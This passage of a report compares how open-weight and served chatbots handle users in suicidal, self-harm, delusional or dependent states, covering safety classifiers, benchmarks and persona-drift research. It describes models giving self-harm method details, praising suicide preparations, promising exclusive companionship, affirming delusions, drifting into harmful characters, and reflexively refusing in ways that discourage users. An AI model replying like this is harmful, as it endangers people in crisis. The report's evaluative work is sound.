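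The August version scored low partly because OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI estimates that poor responses in real traffic fell by 65% on mental health and by about 80% on emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

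The addendum's scores are all for GPT-5 Instant, not gpt-oss. Two days later, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reported gpt-oss scores again, covering self-harm but not mental health or emotional reliance. On those two subjects, gpt-oss might do as badly as the August version of GPT-5, or much better. Both gpt-oss models scored higher than that version on self-harm, but the scores are comparable only if OpenAI kept the test questions the same.

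When comparing served and downloaded models, how the improvement reached people matters more than its size. OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and people who opened the app the next day got the new version automatically. Even users who had chosen an older model could benefit through routing.

A correction to gpt-oss would need many more steps to reach users. OpenAI would have to train and publish new weights. People who maintain derivatives would have to rebuild them from those weights, and apps such as Ollama would have to add the new version to their catalogues. Then each person with a copy would have to hear about the new version, download another 12.8 GiB and stop using the old one. Someone who has grown attached to a local companion may not want to switch, because the new version could have a different personality.

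Updating is itself a protection, and it depends on the provider. It is easy to overlook because people don't usually think of it as a chatbot feature.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer gpt-oss chat model. In August 2026 it was still using gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own chip (OpenAI, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). The releases OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 included several GPT-6 models and an image generator but no open-weight model. So anyone running gpt-oss-20b today almost certainly has the August 2025 weights, which predate the October work on distress.

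At this stage, vulnerable users of a downloaded model probably lose more by missing the provider's corrections than they gain by avoiding its bad updates. Companies only recently began to measure how chatbots treat people with psychosis or a strong attachment to the chatbot, and they are still finding serious faults. Avoiding bad updates is still a real benefit. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in 2024 and 2025, and a change of that kind would reach every ChatGPT user at once but would not affect a model that someone had already downloaded.

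### A classifier that anyone can download

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss in the same two sizes, fine-tuned to label text instead of chatting. App makers can use it to rebuild part of the checking that ChatGPT's classifiers do.

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It never sees the rules behind the labels, so a developer who changes the rules has to train it again. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the new model reads the rules each time:

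1. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language. It might ask for the label "urgent" if the writer describes a current plan to end their life, "concern" if they wish they were dead but mention no plan, and "none" for news, fiction or other people's experiences.
2. The app sends the model this policy together with the text to check, which can be a single message, an answer or a whole chat.
3. The model writes out how the policy applies to the text and then gives a label.
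4. The app does something with the label. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to decide what, if anything, that should be.

This suits small developers, who rarely have thousands of labelled crisis messages. They can also read the model's reasoning when a label looks wrong and fix the policy the same day.

In its main test of accuracy, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The small version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for ordinary gpt-oss-20b and 52.2% for the tool that OpenAI uses internally. The figures look low because the scoring is strict. OpenAI did not report a separate score for detecting self-harm, so the results are only a rough guide to how gpt-oss-safeguard would do with someone in crisis.

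OpenAI mentions two weaknesses of gpt-oss-safeguard. It can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and it is slow because it reasons before it labels. To reduce the delay when checking for self-harm in its own products, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier first and passes only the flagged material to the reasoning tool. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. A home user would have to run this kind of reasoning on a single laptop.

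ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents the model as suitable for classifying content about self-harm, among other subjects. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, also welcomes the model as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. OpenAI had listed this permanence among the risks of gpt-oss. For a safety classifier it is mostly an advantage, though old copies will stay in use after better versions appear.

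The policy still has to come from somewhere. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists the six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role-play
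- age-restricted goods and services

Suicide and self-harm are not on the list. The policy on body ideals may help teenagers at risk of an eating disorder, and the one on dangerous activities might catch some self-harm, but a developer who wants to detect suicidal thoughts has to write a policy or find one elsewhere. OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it doesn't reflect all of its internal policies.

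The omission is odd, because OpenAI regards self-harm as a risk for this age group. ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August 2026, has safeguards on self-harm and can notify parents in some high-risk situations, according to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Perhaps OpenAI thought a generic policy on suicide would give developers false confidence, but without one, a small developer may have no suicide policy at all.

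The ready-made policies also focus on content, while emotional dependence shows up in how a model behaves over weeks. The organisation everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI on the policies, has written a separate policy on exclusivity and over-reliance.

### Fitting two models on one home computer

A computer with 16 GB of memory can hold either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the classifier that would check its conversations, but not both at once. The chat model takes 12.8 GiB. The classifier has the same number of weights, so it should take about the same, and TechInformed reports that it fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB. Together they would need about 25.6 GiB, before counting the operating system and the memory that holds the conversation.

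The program could load one model at a time, but few people would put up with the delay for long. Every exchange needs at least two changes of model, and each change takes four or five seconds if the drive reads 3 gigabytes a second.

A smaller chat model doesn't solve the problem either, because even a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits, with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beside it, would leave the machine no memory for anything else. A much smaller classifier would fit, since one with a billion weights needs only about half a gigabyte at 4 bits, but it is likely to miss more. A machine with 32 GB of memory can hold both 20b models, with roughly 6 GiB to spare.

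The least demanding solution is to use one model for both replying and labelling. The program can send gpt-oss-20b the conversation as usual, then send the same text again with a policy and a request for a label. This takes extra time but hardly any extra memory. On OpenAI's strict test, gpt-oss-20b is about 11 percentage points less accurate than the specialised classifier.

Using gpt-oss-safeguard as the chat model is a bad idea. OpenAI advises against it, and the smaller version scored 83.5% on hard conversations about self-harm intent, compared with 89.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

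If gpt-oss-20b fails to recognise an indirect remark about suicide when it is chatting, it may well fail again if it is also used to label messages. A separate classifier is more likely to make different mistakes from the chat model.

### How well open models spot suicide risk

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a model small enough to run at home could do this job. The researchers collected posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and domestic violence. Four mental health professionals labelled 600 of these posts for testing, marking any of seven kinds of crisis and whether each was current or past. The researchers asked 15 language models to assign the same labels, giving them written definitions, exceptions and examples. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy in essentially the same way, but the researchers didn't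 test that model.

They separated passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead, from active ones that involve intent, a method or preparation. Of the 600 posts, 414 showed some kind of crisis, including 54 with current active thoughts, and 186 showed none. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Byun and colleagues report. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that were right, and recall is the share of real cases that it found.

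| Model | Current active suicidal thoughts found (of 54) | Crisis posts labelled "no crisis" (of 414) | Non-crisis posts flagged (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 110 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 26 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41 | 50 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 11 | 23 |

The models that fit on an ordinary home computer are clearly worse. Qwen3-8B missed 24 of the 54 most urgent posts, and gpt-oss-20b missed 13. Llama-3.1-8B missed slightly fewer but raised false alarms on two-fifths of the posts that showed no crisis. The larger gpt-oss model missed only one, four fewer than GPT-5, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

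The table counts it as a miss when a model labelled an active case as passive, but an app that shows a helpline for either label would still have shown one. Active and passive cases are hard to tell apart, and even GPT-5 and Claude sometimes confused them. The number of crisis posts that a model labelled "no crisis" is a better guide to how often an app would do nothing. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 50 out of 414, about one in eight.

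An app maker could probably improve on that by changing the instructions. The researchers told the models to leave uncertain cases unlabelled, which makes sense for a clinical dataset. If an app only displays a phone number, its maker could tell the model to label those cases instead, because a mistaken label would do little harm.

More training helps too. Byun and colleagues released versions of three models that they had trained further for this task. The smallest, with 14 billion weights, labelled 75% of the posts exactly right, up from about 72% before the extra training. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up 7 GB, so it could run alongside a small chat model on a 16 GB machine.

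It is unclear how far these results apply to conversations. People who post on a forum about suicide tend to explain their situation in one go, and the forum supplies part of the context. In a chat, the same information may emerge in fragments over an hour, mixed with jokes and unrelated questions. A classifier running on a laptop would probably do worse than these figures suggest unless it read the whole conversation.

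### Two layers in 20,000 real conversations

Even a mediocre classifier can be useful if the chat model catches some of what it misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied this with conversations from Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, so they had an interest in a good result.

Ash has two independent safety layers. The first is the chat model, which Slingshot trained on anonymised psychotherapy data and which gives out crisis resources when it detects a risk. In the second, a fast classifier flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model confirms or rejects each flag. A confirmed flag displays a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chat model has written.

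The researchers took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use. A language model judged every conversation four times and picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinical psychologists read the rest and found a genuine risk in 80. The chat model had given the user crisis resources in 77 of those. The three conversations where it gave none all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the last message.

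If all 456 of the classifier's catches were genuine, it missed about 15% of cases. The chat model failed in 4% of those, so the two together failed in fewer than 1% of all cases. The true combined rate must be somewhat higher, because the psychologists never read the conversations that both the judge and the classifier had passed.

One user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they felt to acting, and later used only the code. The classifier did not flag the coded messages because the words did not mention suicide, but the chat model recognised the symbols and offered crisis resources. A local classifier would be more likely to catch a case like this if it read the whole chat instead of checking each message alone.

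The study is good evidence that a chat model can back up a classifier. It is weaker evidence that a classifier can back up a chat model, which is what a home user would mostly want to know before installing a classifier. The psychologists examined only conversations that the classifier had missed, so the study doesn't show how often the banner appeared when the chat model had failed to help.

An ordinary open-weight model is also unlikely to do as well as Ash's. The researchers ran a set of ten prompts about suicide and self-harm 100 times. Ash's chat model gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time without its classifier, while GPT-5.2 gave them 29% of the time without a system prompt. But Ash is so cautious that it gave direct answers to only about 5% of harmless factual questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. That would put off people who run models at home to get away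 from over-cautious chatbots.

### What a classifier can do without staff

On a private machine, no one checks an alarm before the software acts on it. The response therefore has to be something that does little harm when the alarm is false. Several useful responses meet that standard:

- The app can display a helpline, as Ash and Claude.ai do.
- It can hold back the model's answer and generate another, or show a fixed message that someone wrote with care beforehand.
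- It can make the next part of the conversation more cautious. After a confirmed alarm, Ash monitors the chat model's output more strictly for up to five turns. A local app could do the same, or add stricter instructions to the system prompt, though with gpt-oss-20b the user might override those.
- It can open a safety plan that the user wrote on a better day, or draft a message to a friend for the user to send.

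In the last of these, the user does part of the reviewer's job by deciding whether the alarm is real and whether anyone else should hear about it. This respects their privacy and keeps false alarms from reaching a relative, but it fails when the person is too unwell to press the button or is determined not to.

A local classifier can't phone anyone, ask follow-up questions with a clinician's judgement, or find out why a user has stopped replying. The user can also switch it off, and someone who installed it when calm may do so during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

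The mistakes of a classifier in a local app are also much harder to find. Slingshot learned that its classifier had missed 80 conversations because it had 20,000 conversations to search and psychologists to read the doubtful ones. The maker of a local app has none to read unless users choose to send them in. If the classifier keeps missing a certain way of talking about suicide, the app maker may never find out.

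## Simulated crises: how open and closed models respond without a provider's extra layers

No one can observe how models on private machines respond to people in distress, so researchers simulate the conversations. They send a model messages from an invented or anonymous user, with no system prompt, classifier or helpline banner, and grade the replies. These are roughly the conditions when someone runs an open-weight model at home and leaves the system prompt empty. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the same test measures how much protection comes from the weights alone, as Anthropic's tests did for Claude.

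Two studies from late 2025 compared open and closed models. In one, every open-weight model did worse than the closed model, but in the other, the worst model by far was closed.

### From 18 real cases to 2,160 scenarios

At the MIT Media Lab, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm. Three cases each concerned suicide, psychosis, depression, anorexia, homicide and addiction, which here mostly means dependence on a chatbot. The researchers turned the cases into a test in five steps:

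1. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had happened to the user.
2. It then wrote 120 new scenarios per case, five for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income.
3. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote the user's half of a conversation, about 19 messages on average. The conversation starts harmlessly and then moves through the clinical stages of the condition. Suicide has three stages, homicide has five and the others have four.
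4. The researchers sent these messages one by one to four models, which could also read the conversation so far.
5. GPT-5-mini graded each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no real difference.

GPT-5 was the only closed model of the four. Gemma 3 27B comes from Google and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. Euryale is derived from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A community developer known as Sao10K publishes it, and many people use it for role-play and companionship.

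The researchers also used software to group similar scenarios. The last two columns of the table cover the largest group they report in which suicide was the most common subject (179 scenarios) and the largest in which psychosis was (161 scenarios).

| Model | Replies that improved matters, average | Suicide group: improved / worsened | Psychosis group: improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 91.5% / 7.6% | 84.2% / 14.5% |
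| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 64.1% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 53.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 61.3% / 28.1% | 32.3% / 41.5% |
| Euryale | 25.8% | 29.9% / 57.0% | 18.8% / 67.9% |

Across all the suicide scenarios, 91.9% of GPT-5's replies and 63.1% of Llama's improved the situation, while 58.7% of Euryale's made it worse. Llama and Euryale did worse with users who had psychosis. Only 23.8% of Llama's replies to these users helped and 47.1% did harm, while 61.4% of Euryale's did harm.

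Gemma does better than Llama on average, but it is not clearly safer. In the psychosis group, Gemma helped more often than Llama but also did harm more often. Nearly all of Gemma's replies either helped or harmed, whereas almost three in ten of Llama's replies on psychosis did neither. Llama sometimes just refused, saying, for example, "I can't help with that". For someone with delusions, a model that often refuses to engage may be less dangerous than one that makes things worse half the time.

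Many of Gemma's bad replies were warm and encouraging. One user in a suicide scenario had set up automatic bill payments, written down passwords and prepared a folder of documents for a niece. Gemma called this "a very practical thing to do" and offered quiet company. This resembles the case of the woman who asked about a new home for her dog, except that Gemma could read the earlier, more worrying messages. When a user grieved for a discontinued chatbot, Gemma praised the "genuine connection" and promised to stay.

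### Replies at each stage of a crisis

Stage 1 covers the first signs of trouble. The figures are the share of replies that improved matters.

| Stage | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 44.3% | 35.9% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 53.9% | 44.3% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 63.7% | 46.1% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 67.8% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 (homicide only) | 92.1% | 51.1% | 21.8% | 7.2% |

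Up to stage 4, GPT-5, Gemma and Llama did better as the signs became clearer. Euryale stayed at about 26%, so it gave users no more help as they grew more desperate.

Much of the severe decline that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe at stage 5, in every model except GPT-5, probably comes from how they divided the stages. Only homicide scenarios reach stage 5, and these models did badly on homicide throughout. Gemma did better at stage 5, where 51.1% of its homicide replies improved the situation, compared with 37.8% overall. Llama did about as well at stage 5 (21.8%) as overall (23.6%). Only Euryale clearly got worse, with harmful replies rising from 77.4% overall to 86.5% at stage 5.

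The researchers also stress that 54.8% of all harmful replies came in stages 1 and 2, but those are half of the stages in the test. The rise in scores from stage 1 to stage 4 is better evidence that models miss early signs. However, the conversations were also getting longer, so the rise may understate or overstate the effect of clearer signs.

The user's age, sex and income mattered much less than the choice of model, although the odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for older users than for other adults.

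### How far to trust the ranking

GPT-5 had some advantages in this test. It wrote the scenarios and the users' messages, and the smaller GPT-5-mini graded the replies. A grader may give higher scores to replies in the style of its own model family. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the other models' consistently poor scores suggest real gaps. That argument is not very convincing, because a biased grader would produce the same pattern. But such a bias can't easily explain why Gemma scored more than twice as high as Euryale, since OpenAI made neither of them.

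The grader also read a description of the scenario, including how it would end, which the models did not see. This probably made the stage 1 scores too harsh. In one scenario, a young girl calls the chatbot her secret best friend and is delighted that it remembers her puppy's name. A cheerful reply looks much worse if the grader has read that she will end up crying and struggling to breathe when the chatbot is unavailable. The grader also could not read the earlier messages, so it could not tell whether a model was offering a helpline for the first time or the tenth.

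One of the researchers, who has a background in psychology, checked a random selection of scenarios for plausibility. But the team left comparing the grades with clinicians' grades for future work. The grading also treats a bare "I can't help with that" as neutral in one published example and as harmful in hundreds of other cases. This difference makes Llama's scores in particular harder to interpret, though the context may justify it.

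GPT-5 wrote all the users' messages in this test in advance, so the users never calm down in response to a reply. The percentages therefore measure how suitable the replies were, but don't show what would have happened to a real person. They also depend heavily on the choice of cases. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test for psychosis and mania, for example, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored only 27.3%. The ranking of the models within one test is more informative than any single percentage.

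Euryale's result is the most worrying one for people who use local companions, but its cause is unclear. The researchers did not test Llama 3.3, the model Euryale is derived from. Llama 3.3 differs from Llama 4 Maverick in size, design and training. Any of these differences, or Sao10K's fine-tuning, could explain part of the 18-point gap between Euryale and Maverick. Experiments that compare the same model before and after fine-tuning are better evidence of what fine-tuning does.

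The cause matters less to the person using Euryale, who may have chosen it because it writes good stories and never thought about how it handles conversations about suicide. A companion app would normally add a system prompt that describes a character, which could make Euryale's replies better or worse.

### Why one study changed its conclusion about open models

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models respond to 2,044 messages taken from 12 public datasets, which include counselling transcripts, forum posts and artificial conversations. The messages cover six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and acute anxiety, but about 60% show no crisis. Each model answered every message three times, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, which produced 30,660 replies.

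GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists, practitioners and academics with experience of mental health problems. The journal version of *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared its scores with those of two human experts. GPT-4o-mini came within one point of the experts' scores 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two experts. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies, which received the lowest average score of the five models.

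The table gives the share of replies with the lowest score, 1. The final column adds other low-scoring replies to self-harm messages.

| Model | Weights | All messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | Self-harm, scores up to 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% | 3.12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% | 5.04% |
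| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% | 12.95% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% | 28.30% |

The percentages for all messages are low mainly because most messages come from people who are not in crisis. Grok gave a harmful reply to more than one in six messages about self-harm.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, covered only GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers reported that Llama, the open-weight model, failed more often than the two commercial ones. With only one open model, they could not separate the effect of publishing the weights from the effect of Meta's training.

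The two models they added later didn't fit the pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, gave fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o-mini on both suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Grok 4 Fast, a closed model from xAI, did far worse than Llama. Arnaiz-Rodriguez therefore concludes that training and safety engineering matter more than a model's size or openness. This conclusion fits the data well, but readers can easily miss that because the journal version still counts Llama as its only open-weight model. One passage also ranks Llama last, which contradicts the paper's figures.

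Five models are too few to show that openness makes no difference on average. The gap between the two open models is also uncertain. On self-harm, DeepSeek gave 8 harmful replies out of 417 and Llama gave 20, but each model was tested on only 139 messages, three times each. One good open model is enough to show that a model with published weights can reply well, and Grok's results show that keeping the weights private does not guarantee good replies.

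Protections trained into a model therefore stay in its weights wherever it runs, but some developers train in much more protection than others. People who choose a local model mainly for its speed or writing style usually don't realize they are also choosing how it will respond in a crisis.

DeepSeek's good result mostly benefits people who use open-weight models through a company. The model has about 670 billion weights, which would take up about 335 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Llama 4 Scout would need about 55 GB and Euryale 35 GB. Of the open models in the two studies, only Gemma, at about 13.5 GB, fits on a fairly ordinary home computer. Small models can give good replies, since GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, did best of all, but OpenAI has not published its weights.

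### When people do not state the risk

Both studies found that models respond better to people who say plainly that they are in danger. In the MIT test, anorexia and depression produced some of the best results. Even Gemma's replies on anorexia improved matters 81.0% of the time. Users in those scenarios described easily recognised symptoms such as weight loss, constant cold and weakness. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that models learned from forums and therapy transcripts in which people name their symptoms, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

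The Northeastern researchers often saw safeguards on eating disorders fail, especially in tests where they hid the user's intent. A model may therefore recognise starvation only when someone describes its effects openly.

In *Between Help and Harm*, the most dangerous replies often followed factual questions that did not mention the user's own feelings. Llama 4 Scout answered one such question with detailed information that could have helped someone end their life. Grok often gave a brief warning and then instructions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez argues that this can be especially misleading because the warning makes the answer look responsible.

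GPT-4o-mini's weakness was that it often told suicidal users it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. About 27% of its replies on suicidal thoughts received a middling score, usually for this reason. Such a reply contains no dangerous information, but it may discourage someone who has just found the courage to mention suicide.

GPT-4o-mini also overlooked risks in its replies that it could recognise when asked. The researchers had first used it to label the test messages, and it labelled one question as self-harm but later answered it as ordinary biology. A model may therefore fail to act on a risk during a chat but still identify it when asked for a label, which strengthens the case for using one model to both label messages and reply to them on a small computer.

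The models commonly gave US helplines even though the researchers worked outside the United States. This is one of the easier faults for a local app to correct, since it can ask for the user's country once and put the right helpline number in the system prompt. Both studies used English, so they are poor evidence of how the models respond to people who write in other languages.

### Newer tests and specialised models

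*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six general models with six specialised for mental health or medicine. It reused the messages and the five-point scale from *Between Help and Harm*, so its results are not fully independent of that study. GPT-5.1 ranked first for its replies to people in crisis. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, ranked second and fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third.

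In a separate task, the models read Reddit posts and judged the writers' suicide risk. The scores measure how well each model distinguished posts with some risk from posts with none. They combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Qwen3 scored 0.81, about the same as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek scored 0.78 and Claude 0.73.

Xiong and colleagues found that the specialised models, which people have adapted for psychological conversation, were consistently worse than the general ones at recognising and handling crises. SoulChat2 scored 0.59 on the suicide-risk task and Simpsybot 0.48. Both also did very badly at recognising violent thoughts, and Simpsybot identified no cases correctly. Someone looking for support could reasonably assume that these models are safer than a general model.

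Size probably explains part of the difference. The 70-billion-weight version of Meditron3, a medical model, scored 0.77 at identifying the type of crisis. The 8-billion-weight version, the one that would fit on a laptop, scored 0.57. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.94, but its score means little because the researchers used its own labels as the correct answers.

Despite its strong results elsewhere, DeepSeek ranked tenth of the 12 models at resisting deliberate attacks (jailbreaks). For most people in distress, jailbreak resistance matters less than how the model answers an honest message, but it could matter for someone who gives a false reason for asking a dangerous question.

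*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), from the mental health care company Spring Health, is a more thorough test of conversations about suicide. It uses 100 fictional users created with clinicians: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. A language model plays each user and responds to what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot's replies can make the conversation go better or worse. Some simulated users give up in apparent frustration, which the scripted users in the MIT study could not do.

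Another model then grades the whole conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot notices possible signs of suicide risk
- whether it asks clear questions to confirm the risk
- whether it guides the user towards human help
- whether its style is supportive
- whether it is honest about the limits of AI and avoids encouraging harm

The grader answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes-or-no, so a developer can see which mistake lowered the score. Clinicians who used the same criteria had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the grader agreed with the clinicians about as well.

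VERA-MH also measures whether a model helps the user, which OpenAI's self-harm scores for gpt-oss do not, so a cold refusal would score badly. The test covers only the text of the conversation, not pop-ups or escalation to a human, so it suits a model that has neither.

Belli and colleagues have so far reported results only for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. But the code is public, and they estimate that evaluating one provider's model costs about $220. At that price, a developer could test every size of an open-weight model before publishing it, and even a hobbyist could test a popular role-play derivative.

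## Long emotional conversations: an experiment on three open-weight models

The character a model plays can change during a conversation, even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safety training may degrade in long chats. Outsiders can't look inside ChatGPT to find out why, as they can with an open-weight model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while simulated users talked to them about code, writing, their own feelings and the nature of AI.

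The models had no system prompt in these conversations. At 4 bits per weight, the two smaller ones would fit on a powerful home computer.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

During its initial training on text, a model learns to imitate almost any kind of speaker, and the helpful assistant is only its default character. Lu and colleagues wanted to measure how close a model is to that character at any point in a conversation.

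A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen and 80 in Llama. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, the *activations*. Such a list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. If the arrows for two ways of behaving differ consistently, subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that leads from one behaviour to the other. The researchers found the direction that leads to the assistant as follows:

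1. With help from Claude, they listed 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each character and 240 questions to put to all of them, which gave 1,200 answers per character.
2. Another model checked whether each answer really was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not.
3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers, usually at the middle layer. The result is one vector per character.
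4. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average of the character vectors from the ordinary one. The difference is the *Assistant Axis*.

Suppose each average had two numbers instead of thousands, and the assistant's was (4, 2) and the characters' was (1, −2). The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. To find a reply's position on the axis, one multiplies each of its activations by the matching number and adds the results. The assistant's average scores 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and the characters' average scores −1. A lower score means the reply is further from the assistant.

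Moving a model's activations along this axis changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Without the push, it had identified itself as a language model from Alibaba. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to answer harmful requests.

### What moved the models and what kept them in place

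Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of the four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. One of the invented users was a perfectionist graduate student who writes to a chatbot late at night when her therapist is unavailable.

All three models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and mostly did so during writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI. Llama drifted most when the subject was its own nature.

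The messages that came before low scores included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences, and complaints that it was only repeating what its training allowed. The disclosures could be as undramatic as a user saying their hands had shaken badly during a pottery class. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the scores from falling.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. That is plausible, but they didn't test the previous position as a predictor, and a user's latest message also reflects the conversation so far.

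If they are right, a drifted model can return to its usual behavior quite quickly. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused about half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. This is little help to someone in distress, who is likely to keep talking about it instead of making ordinary requests.

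The simulated users may have exaggerated the drift, because they were told the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which is not why people talk to chatbots. But they had the same instructions for every subject, so this doesn't easily explain why the models drifted more in therapy conversations than in coding ones.

The three models are also fairly old, and none of them reasoned before answering. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found drift. The amount of drift varied widely, and neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted it. So practical work does not prevent drift indefinitely in every model, though some of these sessions ran to hundreds of steps, far longer than 15 turns.

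### Does drift lead to harmful answers?

To test this, Lu and colleagues told each model to play one of the 275 characters and asked it a harmless question. They recorded its position, then asked a harmful question, such as one about running a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful questions.

The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squared, these figures mean that position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the differences between openings. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. Models close to the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers, so a high score on this test was more informative than a low one.

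All the movement in this test came from instructions to play a character, and the harmful questions were mostly about hurting or cheating other people. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when a model drifts during an evening of conversation with a lonely person. For that, Lu and colleagues relied on case studies in which a person or another model played the user.

In one conversation, the user told Qwen that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen without judgement. When the user considered going off-grid, it promised to "walk with you there". The user then said they would never talk to anyone else again, and Qwen promised to stay forever and did not encourage them to contact anyone else. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Qwen's position on the axis fell slowly throughout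 the conversation.

Llama was cautious at first with a user who was growing attached to it, and said its purpose was to provide assistance. Later it claimed it had never met anyone like them. Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a plain-language account of the research, describes Llama as gradually becoming the user's romantic companion. When the user wrote about wanting to leave the world behind, Llama answered approvingly and did not treat this as an emergency.

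A third conversation concerned delusions. The user believed they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had hedged earlier, assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer.

The researchers chose these simulated conversations as illustrations. They show that ordinary copies of Qwen and Llama can fail in this way without the user tricking them, but not how often this happens.

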